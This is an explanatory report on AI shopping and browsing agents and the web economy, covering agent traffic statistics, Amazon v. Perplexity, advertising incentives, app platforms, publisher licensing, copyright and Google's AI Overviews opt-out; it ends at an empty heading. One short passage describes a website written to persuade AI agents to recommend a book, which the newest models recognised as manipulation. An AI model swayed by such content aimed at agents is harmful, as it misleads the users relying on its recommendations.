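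Companies that protect and deliver websites also measure how much of the traffic comes from agents. The table shows figures that Le Hegaret collected from three of them.

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Daily requests from AI agents | Up more than 1,700% in the year to September 2026 |
| DataDome | AI's share of all requests | 1.7% in June 2026, up 82% in a year |
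| Ruishu Information (China) | Share of traffic driven by AI agents | 8–12% by mid-2026, from below 1% in early 2025 |

An increase of 1,700 percent means 18 times as many requests, but that can still be a small share of the total. If agents made one request in 2,000 a year ago, they would now make fewer than one in 100. Cloudflare also found that people's activity on a site accounted for less than half of the traffic on its network in 2026. We can learn little about personal agents from that finding, because the rest of the traffic includes search crawlers, AI training crawlers and older kinds of bot.

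Each company sees only the websites that use its services, and the companies count different things, so nobody can combine their figures into a share for the whole web. They also sell tools for managing bots, so they have an interest in drawing attention to the subject. But they may miss agents that look like ordinary browsers.

### Why agents rarely reach the checkout

HUMAN Security, another company that detects bots, found that 79 percent of agent visits in June 2026 were to product and search pages and only 2.3 percent were to checkout and payment pages. At first sight, people seem to let agents browse products but not buy them.

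The two percentages are weaker evidence of that than they appear. If each visit is to one page, agents opened about 34 product and search pages for every checkout or payment page. An agent that completed its task by comparing 34 kettles and buying one would produce the same ratio. Knowing whether 2.3 percent is low requires the same figure for human shoppers on those sites.

The figures also mix different kinds of site. E-commerce sites received 43.8 percent of agent traffic, media sites 41.3 percent and travel sites 13.5 percent. Someone who asks an agent to summarise the news has nothing to pay for. E-commerce and travel sites together received only 57.3 percent, so either the 79 percent includes search pages on media sites or HUMAN calculated it from a narrower group of visits.

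Distrust probably explains some of the gap. Guillaud writes that Emma Roth, a journalist at The Verge, had Muse pick out clothes on Amazon in her size and chosen colours. She then removed the items she didn't want and approved the order herself. Checking the order took her little time, and the agent had already done the tedious part. Thompson bought his studio equipment in much the same way, and purchases like these would leave few traces of agents in payment data.

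Some sites block agents, and some agents stop before paying. But Comet, Perplexity's browser, generated 47.6 percent of the agent traffic that HUMAN counted in June, and no court order kept it out of Amazon that month. The date of the figures matters more than these limits, because Muse and Dots did not launch until September. The June figures therefore mostly describe people who had chosen an experimental browser or a developer's tool.

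A better measure would start with tasks in which the user wanted to buy something, and record how often the agent paid, handed over to the user or gave up. If handovers remained common after agents became reliable, that would suggest people want to make the final decision themselves. If agents mostly gave up at the login page, blocked access would be the more likely reason for unfinished purchases.

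### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products did not have permission to use the Amazon store. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop in a customer's account. Browsers normally send each site a user-agent string, a short text that identifies the visiting program. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

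Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It alleged that Perplexity's Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself, and that this broke Amazon's terms of service and two computer-crime laws. The main one was the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, and the other was a similar Californian law. On March 9, 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court found Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, and that the customers' permission made no difference. The appeals court suspended the order on March 30, according to a blog post by Kaizen.

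#### Who is visiting the shop

The appeal turned on whether Perplexity or its user "accesses" Amazon's computers. When a customer asks the Assistant to find a kettle, the following happens:

1. The browser on the customer's own computer requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
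4. The browser on the customer's computer carries out the click.

Perplexity compared its Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout. Amazon replied that autofill does not decide where to go next, whereas Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant through the shop. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what an AI agent does.

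On August 4 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals sided with Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. Rijo (2026) explains the court's reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as a person. They considered the Assistant a tool, so its user is the one who accesses Amazon. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but the judges held that this alone does not amount to entering Amazon's servers. They rejected the claim under California law for the same reason.

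The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). But their ruling was narrow. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes them as saying "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds.

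Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges.

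*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's new accusation that Perplexity's servers behaved differently from what the company had told the judges. The judges' reasoning relied on an account in which those servers never contact Amazon's directly. If that account is wrong, Perplexity would lose much of its defence.

#### What the ruling means for Muse

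The ruling does not require any shop to admit agents. Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking conditions the customers had agreed to. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

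Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects account data. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, because Meta keeps them in secure storage that lets the agent use them without reading them. Amazon also argues more generally that a food delivery app should not take orders for a restaurant that has not agreed to take part.

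The Perplexity ruling may also help Meta less than it seems to, because Comet loads Amazon's pages on the customer's own computer, while Muse and Dots use browsers on computers in the cloud. A court could therefore decide that Meta, rather than the customer, is accessing Amazon, or it could treat the cloud computer as another of the customer's tools. The August decision does not settle that question.

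Even where the law favours an agent, an online shop can look for signs that a program is clicking and show it a CAPTCHA. Agents that imitate people more closely are harder to detect, but a company as visible as Meta has to consider lawsuits and bad publicity before releasing one. Smaller developers may take more risks.

### Why a shop that sells advertising loses

Amazon turns agents away, even though it still gets a sale when an agent buys a kettle there. Advertising may be one reason. Manufacturers pay Amazon to show their products near the top of its search results, labeled "sponsored", because shoppers look at the page.

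Suppose a shop keeps $3 from the sale of a $40 kettle and charges manufacturers $1 for each click on a sponsored listing. A person who clicks on two sponsored kettles and then buys one brings in $5. If an agent reads the whole page, skips the sponsored listings and buys the same kettle, the shop earns $3, or 40 percent less. If the agent opens the sponsored listings, the manufacturers have paid for clicks on listings that no shopper saw, and they will probably offer less per click in future. The shop also loses the chance that someone shopping for a kettle notices other products.

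Research supports the idea that agents respond to advertising differently from people. Guillaud describes a study, led by management professor Akshit Kumar, which found that agents were less inclined to recommend products with a "sponsored" label. Some agents favoured products at the top of the page and others favoured the middle or bottom, and the preference changed between versions of the same model. A shop would find it hard to charge extra for the best position when that position varies between agents and can change with a new version.

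Direct appeals to agents may not work either. Mollick made a version of his new book's website for agents that explained why they might recommend the book to their users. The newest models did not recommend it, but pointed out that the site seemed designed to manipulate them. Time magazine is nevertheless experimenting with advertisements aimed at agents, alongside versions of its articles that agents can read more easily.

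Amazon has its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, which it can steer towards products it wants to promote. It earns more when customers use this agent than when they use another company's. Amazon would therefore have a reason to exclude Muse even if Meta fixed every problem on Amazon's list, though its complaints about security could still be true.

Amazon also told Business Insider that outside agents bypass the personal recommendations on its pages and so show customers products chosen without using their shopping history. That may be a loss for some customers, but others might prefer an agent that takes account of their purchases elsewhere and doesn't favor what Amazon wants to sell.

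### What Apple and Google control

On a phone, an agent also needs the cooperation of the company that makes the operating system. An iPhone keeps apps separate, so an agent's app cannot normally read another app's screen or press its buttons. It can use only the actions that the other app's developer offers through Apple's system. Android lets users grant broader access, but Google sets rules for how apps in its store may use it. Both companies can also give their own assistants abilities that they deny to others.

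Muse and Dots avoid part of this control because they run in the cloud and need the phone only to send and receive the user's messages. This works for a hotel with a website, but it doesn't help with a service that exists only as an app or a bank that asks customers to confirm each payment on their phones.

In September 2026 OpenAI added features that compete more directly with the app stores. ChatGPT now suggests apps during a conversation, and users can connect and use them there. Developers can build interactive panels inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI reviews their plug-ins before offering them. "Sign in with ChatGPT" lets people use their ChatGPT identity and AI allowance in other companies' products, and 16 partners supported it at launch. OpenAI also opened a marketplace for business software from more than 30 partners, including Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow.

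OpenAI announced no way for developers to charge users through ChatGPT or share revenue with the company. Parekh counts the announcement as OpenAI's fourth attempt at something like an app store. Earlier attempts included a store for custom chatbots, promised in 2023, and the apps it allowed into ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI is also working on its own phone and operating system, which would free it from Apple's and Google's rules if enough people bought the phone.

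Chesky told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT needed an operating system and a full set of developer tools before it could be an app store like the iPhone's. He kept Airbnb out when ChatGPT first allowed apps. He expects agents and apps to merge eventually, but says it is "really up to Apple or Google, or somebody" to build the platform. In the meantime, Airbnb has added AI search to its own app.

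### Who gains by letting agents in

A guesthouse earns as much from an agent's booking as from a person's. It probably pays a booking site for some of its guests, so it may prefer an agent that books directly. The same is true of a plumber or a small shop that sells its own pottery. These businesses also have little power to refuse agents. If the pottery shop blocks Muse, the user may never learn that the shop exists.

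Vendors of business software can gain too, as long as they get paid for what agents do. Customers can spend part of the money they have committed to OpenAI on approved software from its marketplace, which gives Salesforce a new way to sell.

Large marketplaces have more to lose. Amazon would lose advertising income, and Airbnb could become one of several suppliers that an agent compares, even though it earns a fee on every booking. They can also refuse agents and still keep many customers, who will open Amazon or Airbnb themselves if their agent can't. More than $100 billion a year passes through Airbnb's platform. News sites that depend on advertising gain nothing from an agent's visit unless the AI company pays.

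Thompson's prediction that AI will use computers for people therefore depends on whether companies allow agents, as well as on how good the agents are. Small shops and guesthouses have good reasons to allow them, but few people kept an app for those businesses anyway. The companies behind some of the most popular apps have the power to block agents and the strongest reasons to do it, so those apps may last longest.

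Websites' power to block agents could shrink as more customers use them. Amazon can ignore the few percent of its customers who use an agent it blocks, but if half of them use one and a rival shop allows it, every blocked search may send a sale to the rival. Amazon would then have to compare the advertising income it protects with the sales it loses, and it might agree to admit agents for a fee.

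## Whether AI companies will pay for the content they use

AI companies could pay publishers for the articles they use to generate answers, which might replace some of the income publishers lose when fewer people visit their sites. Several already pay large publishers, but the known sums are small compared with those publishers' revenue, and most websites get nothing.

### Licensing deals

In a licensing deal, an AI company buys the right to use a publisher's archive, its new articles or both. Some contracts cover training, and others let the company quote and link to articles in answers to users. OpenAI has signed deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, News Corp and the Washington Post, among others.

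An AI company may want a licence even for articles that its crawler could fetch for free. Under a licence, the publisher can also supply paywalled stories, in a clean format and as soon as they appear, and it has less reason to sue.

The parties usually keep the terms secret, but reporters have learned some of them. The Wall Street Journal valued News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's products. It later reported that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Reuters put Google's deal with Reddit at about $60 million a year. The table compares these fees with each company's revenue in 2024.

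| Deal | Reported yearly fee | Seller's yearly revenue | Fee as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | About $50 million | $10.1 billion | 0.5% |
| New York Times and Amazon | $20–25 million | $2.6 billion | 0.8–1.0% |
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million | $1.3 billion | 4.6% |

Comparing Amazon's fee with the Times's total revenue understates the fee's value, because most of that revenue comes from subscriptions. The Times's advertising revenue was just over $500 million in 2024. If lost visits cut that by 10 percent, the Times would lose about $50 million a year, and Amazon's fee would replace 40 to 50 percent of the loss. Five such deals would bring in $100 million to $125 million, enough to cover a 20 to 25 percent fall in advertising revenue. The Times would also keep nearly all of that money, because it has already paid for the articles.

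Licensing income could therefore make up for a moderate loss of advertising revenue at a publisher as strong as the Times. But it would not replace the new subscribers the Times finds among casual visitors, and few publishers could sign five deals of that size.

### What copyright law requires

AI companies have more reason to buy licences for content if a court might punish them for using it without one. In the United States, that depends mainly on whether the use counts as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

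*Market Design for AI* summarises two rulings from 2025 that mostly favoured the AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought, but not on copies it had downloaded from pirate sites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another court accepted Meta's training on pirated books, but stressed that authors with better evidence might have won. A third court had earlier ruled against Ross Intelligence, an AI developer that used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to build a competing research tool, and Ross appealed.

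Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle authors' claims over pirated books. The settlement is a poor guide to the price of web pages, because it compensated authors for piracy, and a crawler can usually fetch an open page without pirating anything.

These rulings don't settle whether AI search services can lawfully use current articles to answer questions. To answer a question about today's news, a service has to copy passages from those articles. The answer may replace a visit to them, which makes harm to the publisher easier to show than it is with training. But copyright protects an article's wording, not the facts in it, so an answer that reports the facts in new words may be lawful even if nobody visits the article.

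Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity over its live answers in 2024. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) examines the case and considers other claims publishers might bring, including unfair competition and unjust enrichment. If courts decide that live answers need permission, licence fees will probably rise. If courts decide that they don't, AI companies will pay mainly for convenience and for access to content they can't fetch themselves.

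Some AI companies already pay for content. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pay the Wikimedia Foundation for a fast, reliable feed of Wikipedia's text, although anyone may reuse the text for free if they follow its licence.

### Charging crawlers for each page

A contract between lawyers makes little sense for a site that would earn a few hundred dollars a year from it. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers about a fifth of websites, introduced an automatic alternative in July 2025. It began to block AI crawlers by default on sites that newly joined its network, and it started testing a system called pay per crawl:

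1. An AI crawler identifies itself and requests a page.
2. Cloudflare replies with the code 402, which means "payment required", and the site's price.
3. The crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, or leaves.
4. If the crawler agrees, Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's owner and passes the money to the site.

The hypothetical advertising-funded site described earlier lost about $239 a month to AI Overviews. If AI companies crawled 10,000 of its pages a month and paid for every one, a price of 2.4 cents a page would make up the loss. That is slightly more than the two cents the site earns from a human visit.

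However, the crawlers would probably fetch fewer pages at that price. A human visitor has to return to see a page again, but an AI company can store a copy and use it to answer thousands of questions. It needs to pay again only when the page may have changed.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and several large publishers, lets a site set licence terms that a program can read. The site links to these terms in its robots.txt file. It can offer its pages for free, ask for credit, or charge a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses a page in an answer. The last option ties payment to how useful the page is, but the site cannot count those answers and has to trust the AI company's records.

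The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has an AI Preferences group (AIPREF) that is drafting a common vocabulary for sites to state how their content may be used. A site could state, for example, that search engines may list a page but AI companies may not train on it. The vocabulary sets no price, and Le Hegaret concludes that such rules fall short of controlling AI crawlers. In practice, a site that wants payment needs to state its terms and have a company like Cloudflare block crawlers that don't accept them.

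### Sharing the revenue from answers

An AI search service can also share revenue with publishers. Perplexity offered some publishers part of its advertising revenue in 2024, and in August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription, and said 80 percent of the revenue would go to publishers. It said it would pay them when people visited their sites, when its answers cited them and when its agent used their pages.

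Under that formula, a million subscribers would bring publishers $48 million a year in total, slightly less than News Corp alone receives from OpenAI. Perplexity set aside $42.5 million to start the scheme.

With revenue sharing, publishers gain if AI search becomes very profitable but bear the risk that it doesn't. A fee for each use avoids some of that risk. In 2025, Microsoft agreed to pay the magazine publisher People Inc. when its Copilot assistant uses the company's articles, regardless of what Copilot earns from the answer.

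### What happened to newspapers that blocked AI crawlers

A publisher can bargain over access only if it is willing to refuse it. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman measured what 30 newspaper sites lost by refusing access before Google launched AI Overviews. They used archived robots.txt files to find the week each site first disallowed AI crawlers. About three-quarters of the sites did so, starting in mid-2023.

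The researchers compared the change in visits at each site that blocked the crawlers with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet blocked them or never did. If visits to one newspaper fell by 10 percent after it blocked the crawlers, while visits to the comparison sites fell by 3 percent, the researchers would attribute a fall of about 7 percent to the blocking.

In the six weeks after blocking AI crawlers, sites had an estimated 7 percent fewer visits than they would have had otherwise. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only the one from Similarweb was clearly different from zero. Another came from a panel that records what people browse, so missing bot visits can't explain it, but the panel is small and the estimate's margin of error includes zero. In a longer follow-up, the effect was no longer clearly different from zero after about 20 weeks.

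The researchers also looked for other explanations. Before the blocking, visits to the blocking sites had followed the same trend as visits to the other sites, and 19 of the 24 blockers changed nothing else in their robots.txt files around the time they blocked. When the researchers assigned blocking dates at random, they found no similar fall.

The loss was concentrated among large sites. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, visits to the 50 largest fell by about 7 percent, while the researchers found no clear effect on the rest. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a newspaper less often once it blocks their crawlers, so fewer people think of typing its address. Chatbots rarely mention small papers anyway, so those papers have less to lose. Traffic estimates are also less accurate for small sites, so the study could have missed an effect on them.

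This explanation is plausible for a fall over several years, but less so for one over six weeks. Blocking a crawler doesn't remove articles that a model has already been trained on, and most chatbot answers in 2023 came from training. The evidence for the size of the fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause. A newspaper that blocks AI search today may lose more, because far more people now use AI search. Some publishers had already removed their blocks in 2024.

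### Why Google is a special case

A newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler without losing visitors from Google, but blocking Google's main crawler would remove it from the search engine that sends websites most of their referrals. Google handles more than 90 percent of general searches in the UK, according to the Competition and Markets Authority.

Google uses pages collected by that same crawler to write AI Overviews. It had long offered a setting that kept pages out of training for its Gemini models, but the setting had no effect on Overviews. Publishers could keep their pages out of Overviews by forbidding Google to show extracts from them, but this also removed the text under their links in ordinary results. Publishers therefore could not refuse AI Overviews without harming their place in search, and Google had little reason to pay for content it could already use.

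#### The new opt-out

On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of AI features in search and out of fine-tuning (extra training that adjusts a finished AI model). Google must also credit publishers with clear links. *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限* (陳, 2026) notes that opting out must not affect whether a site appears in ordinary search results. According to the British Copyright Council, Google must also give publishers data on how people engage with their material in AI features.

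Google has nine months to comply, until early March 2027. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google said in June it was testing the control with a limited number of British sites, and that the company plans to offer it worldwide. The CMA did not require Google to pay anyone, but it expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers in negotiations and says it may take further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

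The opt-out gives a publisher little power if Google can get similar information elsewhere. An Overview typically cites eight pages, so if one publisher withdraws, Google can write nearly the same answer from the other seven. The Overview still appears at the top of the page and takes clicks from the ordinary links, including the publisher's own, so the publisher loses its link in the Overview and gains almost nothing.

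If all eight withdrew, Google might have to show an ordinary results page or offer to pay. But each would be tempted to stay while the others left. Opting out is most useful to a publisher with exclusive information, but even then a rival can often report the same facts a few hours later.

#### The European case

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Over the summer, it sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, with answers due on August 28. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, the replies may determine whether the Commission considers the opt-out sufficient.

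Google launched AI Overviews in France on July 22. In August, a press association asked the French competition authority to make Google pay for them, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). On October 29, five groups that represent magazines, specialist titles and other websites announced a complaint to the European Commission. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the groups have published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures. The Commission's case could lead to binding changes or fines of up to 10 percent of Google's global yearly revenue, but the Commission had not reached a decision as of late October.

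#### The American suits

US publishers have lost their main competition cases so far, all before Amit Mehta, the judge who ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Two newspaper publishers accused Google of tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also take another. In March 2026, Mehta found that they had sued too late and did not take part in the market they said Google had restrained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats News Publishers' 'Monopoly Broth' Antitrust Claims* (2026). Press Gazette reports that the claim faced further problems because Google was demanding content from publishers, whereas tying concerns what customers have to buy, and because the judge did not accept that AI Overviews were a separate product from search.

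Penske Media sued Google under competition law rather than copyright law, an approach the Columbia Journalism Review called innovative. Penske argued that Google's AI Overviews compete unfairly with the sites they draw on. Judge Mehta dismissed the suit on September 30, along with a similar one by the education company Chegg. Bryant (2026) reports in *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* that Mehta accepted that publishers expected traffic in return for their content, but wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement". Montti (2026) points out in *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* that publishers can suffer harm that US competition law does not cover.

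#### Google's own payments

Google has started to pay some publishers. It says about 400 publishers, including the Washington Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times, take part in a pilot to license news for its AI products. *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that Google is reportedly also testing payments for content used in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Nobody has published the terms of those tests, so the payments could be the start of a large new source of income for publishers or a small gesture to regulators.

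### Why a market may pay too little for original work

Even if every AI company had to buy a licence, publishers might earn too little to produce good new work. *Market Design for AI* models this problem with a single AI company that buys training data from many creators. Each creator decides how much effort to put in, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

The first problem is that an AI company that can set the price may pay too little to get the ideal amount of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every unit of a food writer's effort adds $100 to the value of an AI model, and *h* units cost her $5*h*². The tenth unit costs her about $100, so 10 units is best for everyone together. The company would have to pay $100 a unit to get all 10, which would leave it no profit. If it pays $50 a unit, she supplies five and it makes $50 on each, or $250 in total. This is the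 most it can make at any price, so it pays $50 and gets half the ideal effort.

One might expect the company to pay more generously for original work, because it already has plenty of the ordinary kind. The model produces the opposite result, which the paper calls an "originality penalty". It describes each creator's work as

*s* = *X* + *ε* + *βη*

where *X* is the best possible answer to a user's question, *ε* is the creator's own error, which shrinks with effort, and *η* is a trend or bias that creators share. The number *β* measures how closely a creator follows that trend. It is close to zero for an original creator and high for an imitator.

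The market discourages all creators, but it discourages the most original ones more. An original creator's errors are independent of everyone else's, so each unit of her effort is as useful as the last, as in the example, and she puts in about half the ideal effort. Imitators repeat the same bias, so further effort from them soon adds little. Their ideal effort is therefore modest, and a low price reduces their actual effort less. In a very large group of identical imitators, each puts in about 79 percent of the ideal effort.

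The model also predicts a longer-term problem. As an AI model improves, more creators rely on it to help them write, so their work becomes more alike. The AI company then benefits less from training its next model on that work, even though people are still producing new material.

The paper's remedy is an organisation that bargains for all creators at once and divides the money according to how much each contributes. The AI company pays a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on the creators' effort. In the model, this restores the ideal level of effort, but only because the organisation knows exactly what each creator contributes. Real AI companies also compete with one another for content, which could raise prices above what the model predicts. The model covers only payments for training, while publishers' largest known losses come from live answers.

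### Sites too small to bargain alone

Small sites would need such an organisation even if AI companies wanted to pay them. If an AI company offered $100 a year to each of a million sites, the licences would cost $100 million a year, but at $500 of staff and legal time per contract, the paperwork would cost $500 million. The company would do better to sign with a few large publishers and ignore the rest.

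Musicians solved a similar problem by forming collecting societies. A radio station pays one society for the right to play millions of songs, and the society divides the money among songwriters. The founders of RSL set up a similar collective, which any site can join for free. If such a collective won $100 million a year for 100,000 sites, each would receive an average of $1,000 before costs, or about $83 a month, roughly a third of what the invented site lost. Payments would be very uneven if they depended on use, because AI search relies far more on some sites than on others.

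A site like Bouliane's guide to Berlin has a better claim to payment than most, because it collects information that is hard to find elsewhere. But a system that pays by the number of pages would pay him less than the owner of a site with thousands of AI-written articles. To avoid that, the collective would have to judge which pages AI companies need, and only those companies have the records needed to do that.

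AI companies will pay a collective of publishers more if its members can credibly threaten to withdraw their pages together, but competition law often forbids rival businesses from jointly refusing a customer. Small publishers may therefore need an exemption from competition law, which US publishers have tried to use against Google, so far without success.

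## How earlier changes of this kind turned out

People have predicted the end of apps, software or the web several times since 2001, and most of those predictions failed. Some older products did disappear, including the printed Encyclopaedia Britannica. There are too few cases to estimate the odds for AI, and people mostly remember the extreme ones. The cases are more useful for working out why each change failed or succeeded, and whether the same reason still applies in 2026.

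### Predictions that a new interface would take over

#### Agents on the Semantic Web

In *The Semantic Web*, Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001) imagined a woman called Lucy telling her software agent to arrange physical therapy for her mother. In the article's diagram, *Software Agents (image)*, the agent collects details of the treatment, contacts a service that finds providers, and tentatively reserves an appointment at a suitable one. Companies now advertise Muse and Dots for similar errands.

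Programs in 2001 could not interpret ordinary web pages. Site owners therefore had to label their facts in code and link the labels to ontologies, formal vocabularies that define terms and how they relate. A clinic would have had to mark "Tuesday, 3 p.m." as a free appointment in a form that any software agent could interpret. It had little reason to pay for this work until many patients had agents, and patients had little reason to use agents until many clinics had done it.

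In *Semantic Web*, a talk on the field's first 20 years, Hitzler (2021) describes a hype and a crash, and says that people hardly reused the ontologies. Researchers turned to linked datasets and later to knowledge graphs, which are large databases of facts about people, places and things. Labels on web pages spread once site owners gained from them. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched a shared vocabulary in 2011, and a recipe site that uses it can get a star rating shown under its link. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* cites a survey that found one format for such labels on most of the websites it covered.

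Language models can read the clinic's ordinary page, which removes the main technical obstacle. WebMCP has the same incentive problem, because a hotel has to write functions before it knows how many guests will use them. But agents can operate the hotel's ordinary page in the meantime, which Lucy's agent could not have done.

#### Wired's claim that the web was dead

In August 2010, Wired magazine published *The Web Is Dead. Long Live the Internet*, by Chris Anderson and Michael Wolff. They argued that people were leaving the browser for apps, which were more convenient and easier to charge for. A chart showed the web's share of US internet traffic falling to 23 percent.

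The chart showed shares of total traffic, which was growing quickly, mainly because video uses far more data than text. If total traffic grows from 10 units to 100 while the web's share falls from 50 to 23 percent, web traffic still rises from 5 units to 23.

Anderson and Wolff were partly right. People came to spend most of their phone time in apps, and social networks drew readers and advertisers away from websites. But companies with an app usually kept a website too, because new customers found them through search. AI search threatens the website's role in bringing in new customers more directly than apps did.

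#### Messaging bots

Nadella said in March 2016 that "bots are the new apps", eight years before he predicted that business applications would collapse. Facebook opened its Messenger service to bots two weeks later, and Zuckerberg demonstrated how to order flowers by sending a message.

The bots understood too little of what users asked. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2017 that Facebook's bots failed to handle about 70 percent of requests without human help. In January 2018, Facebook closed its own assistant, M, which had relied on human workers for requests its software could not manage.

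Chat was also slow for some tasks. Dan Grover, who worked on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, counted 73 taps to order a pizza from a bot that Microsoft had demonstrated, compared with 16 on Pizza Hut's ordinary menu inside WeChat. WeChat later succeeded with "mini programs", small apps with normal screens that open inside the chat app. With a current model, a customer could order "my usual pizza, but large" in one message, avoiding most of the 73 taps. A customer who wants to browse the menu would still be better off with a screen.

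#### Voice assistants

Apple launched Siri in 2011 and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014. That year Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, predicted that at least half of all searches would use speech or images within five years.

An estimated 42 percent of the US population used a voice assistant in a typical month of 2022, according to a figure cited in *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (Broder and McAfee, 2023). But people used them for simple tasks, such as setting an alarm or playing music, and long spoken requests often went wrong.

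Developers made more than 100,000 "skills" for Alexa. A speaker has no screen to list them on, so customers had to know a skill existed and remember its name. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2 percent of people with an Alexa device had bought anything by voice that year. According to the Wall Street Journal, Amazon's devices division lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

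A product can therefore reach a large part of the population without replacing many apps, so Muse's 10 million accounts are weak evidence of replacement. But today's agents can interpret far more requests than Alexa could in 2018, and they can choose a service without the user naming it.

#### ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store

OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, with partners such as Expedia and Instacart. Users had to find each plugin in a store and switch it on. A developer who met Sam Altman that spring reported that Altman said companies wanted ChatGPT inside their apps more than they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT. OpenAI shut the plugins down in April 2024.

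By then OpenAI had opened the GPT Store, where people could share custom versions of ChatGPT. Users had already made 3 million of these. OpenAI promised to start paying American creators in early 2024, based on how much their versions were used, but began with only a small test group.

Apps have become easier to find because ChatGPT now suggests them during conversations. Income is still a problem for developers who live on what users pay for their apps, because OpenAI has announced no way for them to charge through ChatGPT. This matters little to Expedia, which earns its money from bookings.

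### Products that people did abandon

#### From printed encyclopedias to Wikipedia

Britannica sold about 120,000 printed sets in the United States in 1990, its best year. Sales then collapsed as families began to buy home computers, which often came with a cheap or free encyclopedia on CD-ROM, such as Microsoft's Encarta. Britannica dismissed its American door-to-door sales force in 1996. Wikipedia did not cause the collapse, because it started only in 2001. Britannica sold about 8,000 sets of its 2010 edition and announced in March 2012 that it would not print another.

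The change took 22 years from the sales peak. Wikipedia outlasted the CD-ROMs as well, and Microsoft closed Encarta in 2009. Salespeople and paid editors lost work, but readers still had encyclopedias. Experts who compared science articles for the journal Nature in 2005 found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Britannica rejected the study. The company survived by selling school materials and online subscriptions, and in 2025 it sued Perplexity over AI answers based on its work.

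#### From travel agents to booking sites

Travelocity and Expedia opened in 1996, when most people booked flights through a travel agent. Airlines had already started to cut the commission they paid agents, and the large American airlines stopped paying a standard commission in 2002. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and about 74,000 in 2014, 40 percent fewer.

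Agents who sold simple tickets lost the most. Those who arranged cruises, business travel and complicated holidays offered more than a search form could. The reservation systems that agents used also survived. One of them, Sabre, which American Airlines and IBM built in the early 1960s, became the technology behind Travelocity.

Hotels ended up replacing one intermediary with another. Booking sites often charge them 15 percent or more of the room price, because so many guests start their search there. A personal AI agent with enough users could charge similar commissions.

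#### From installed programs to SaaS

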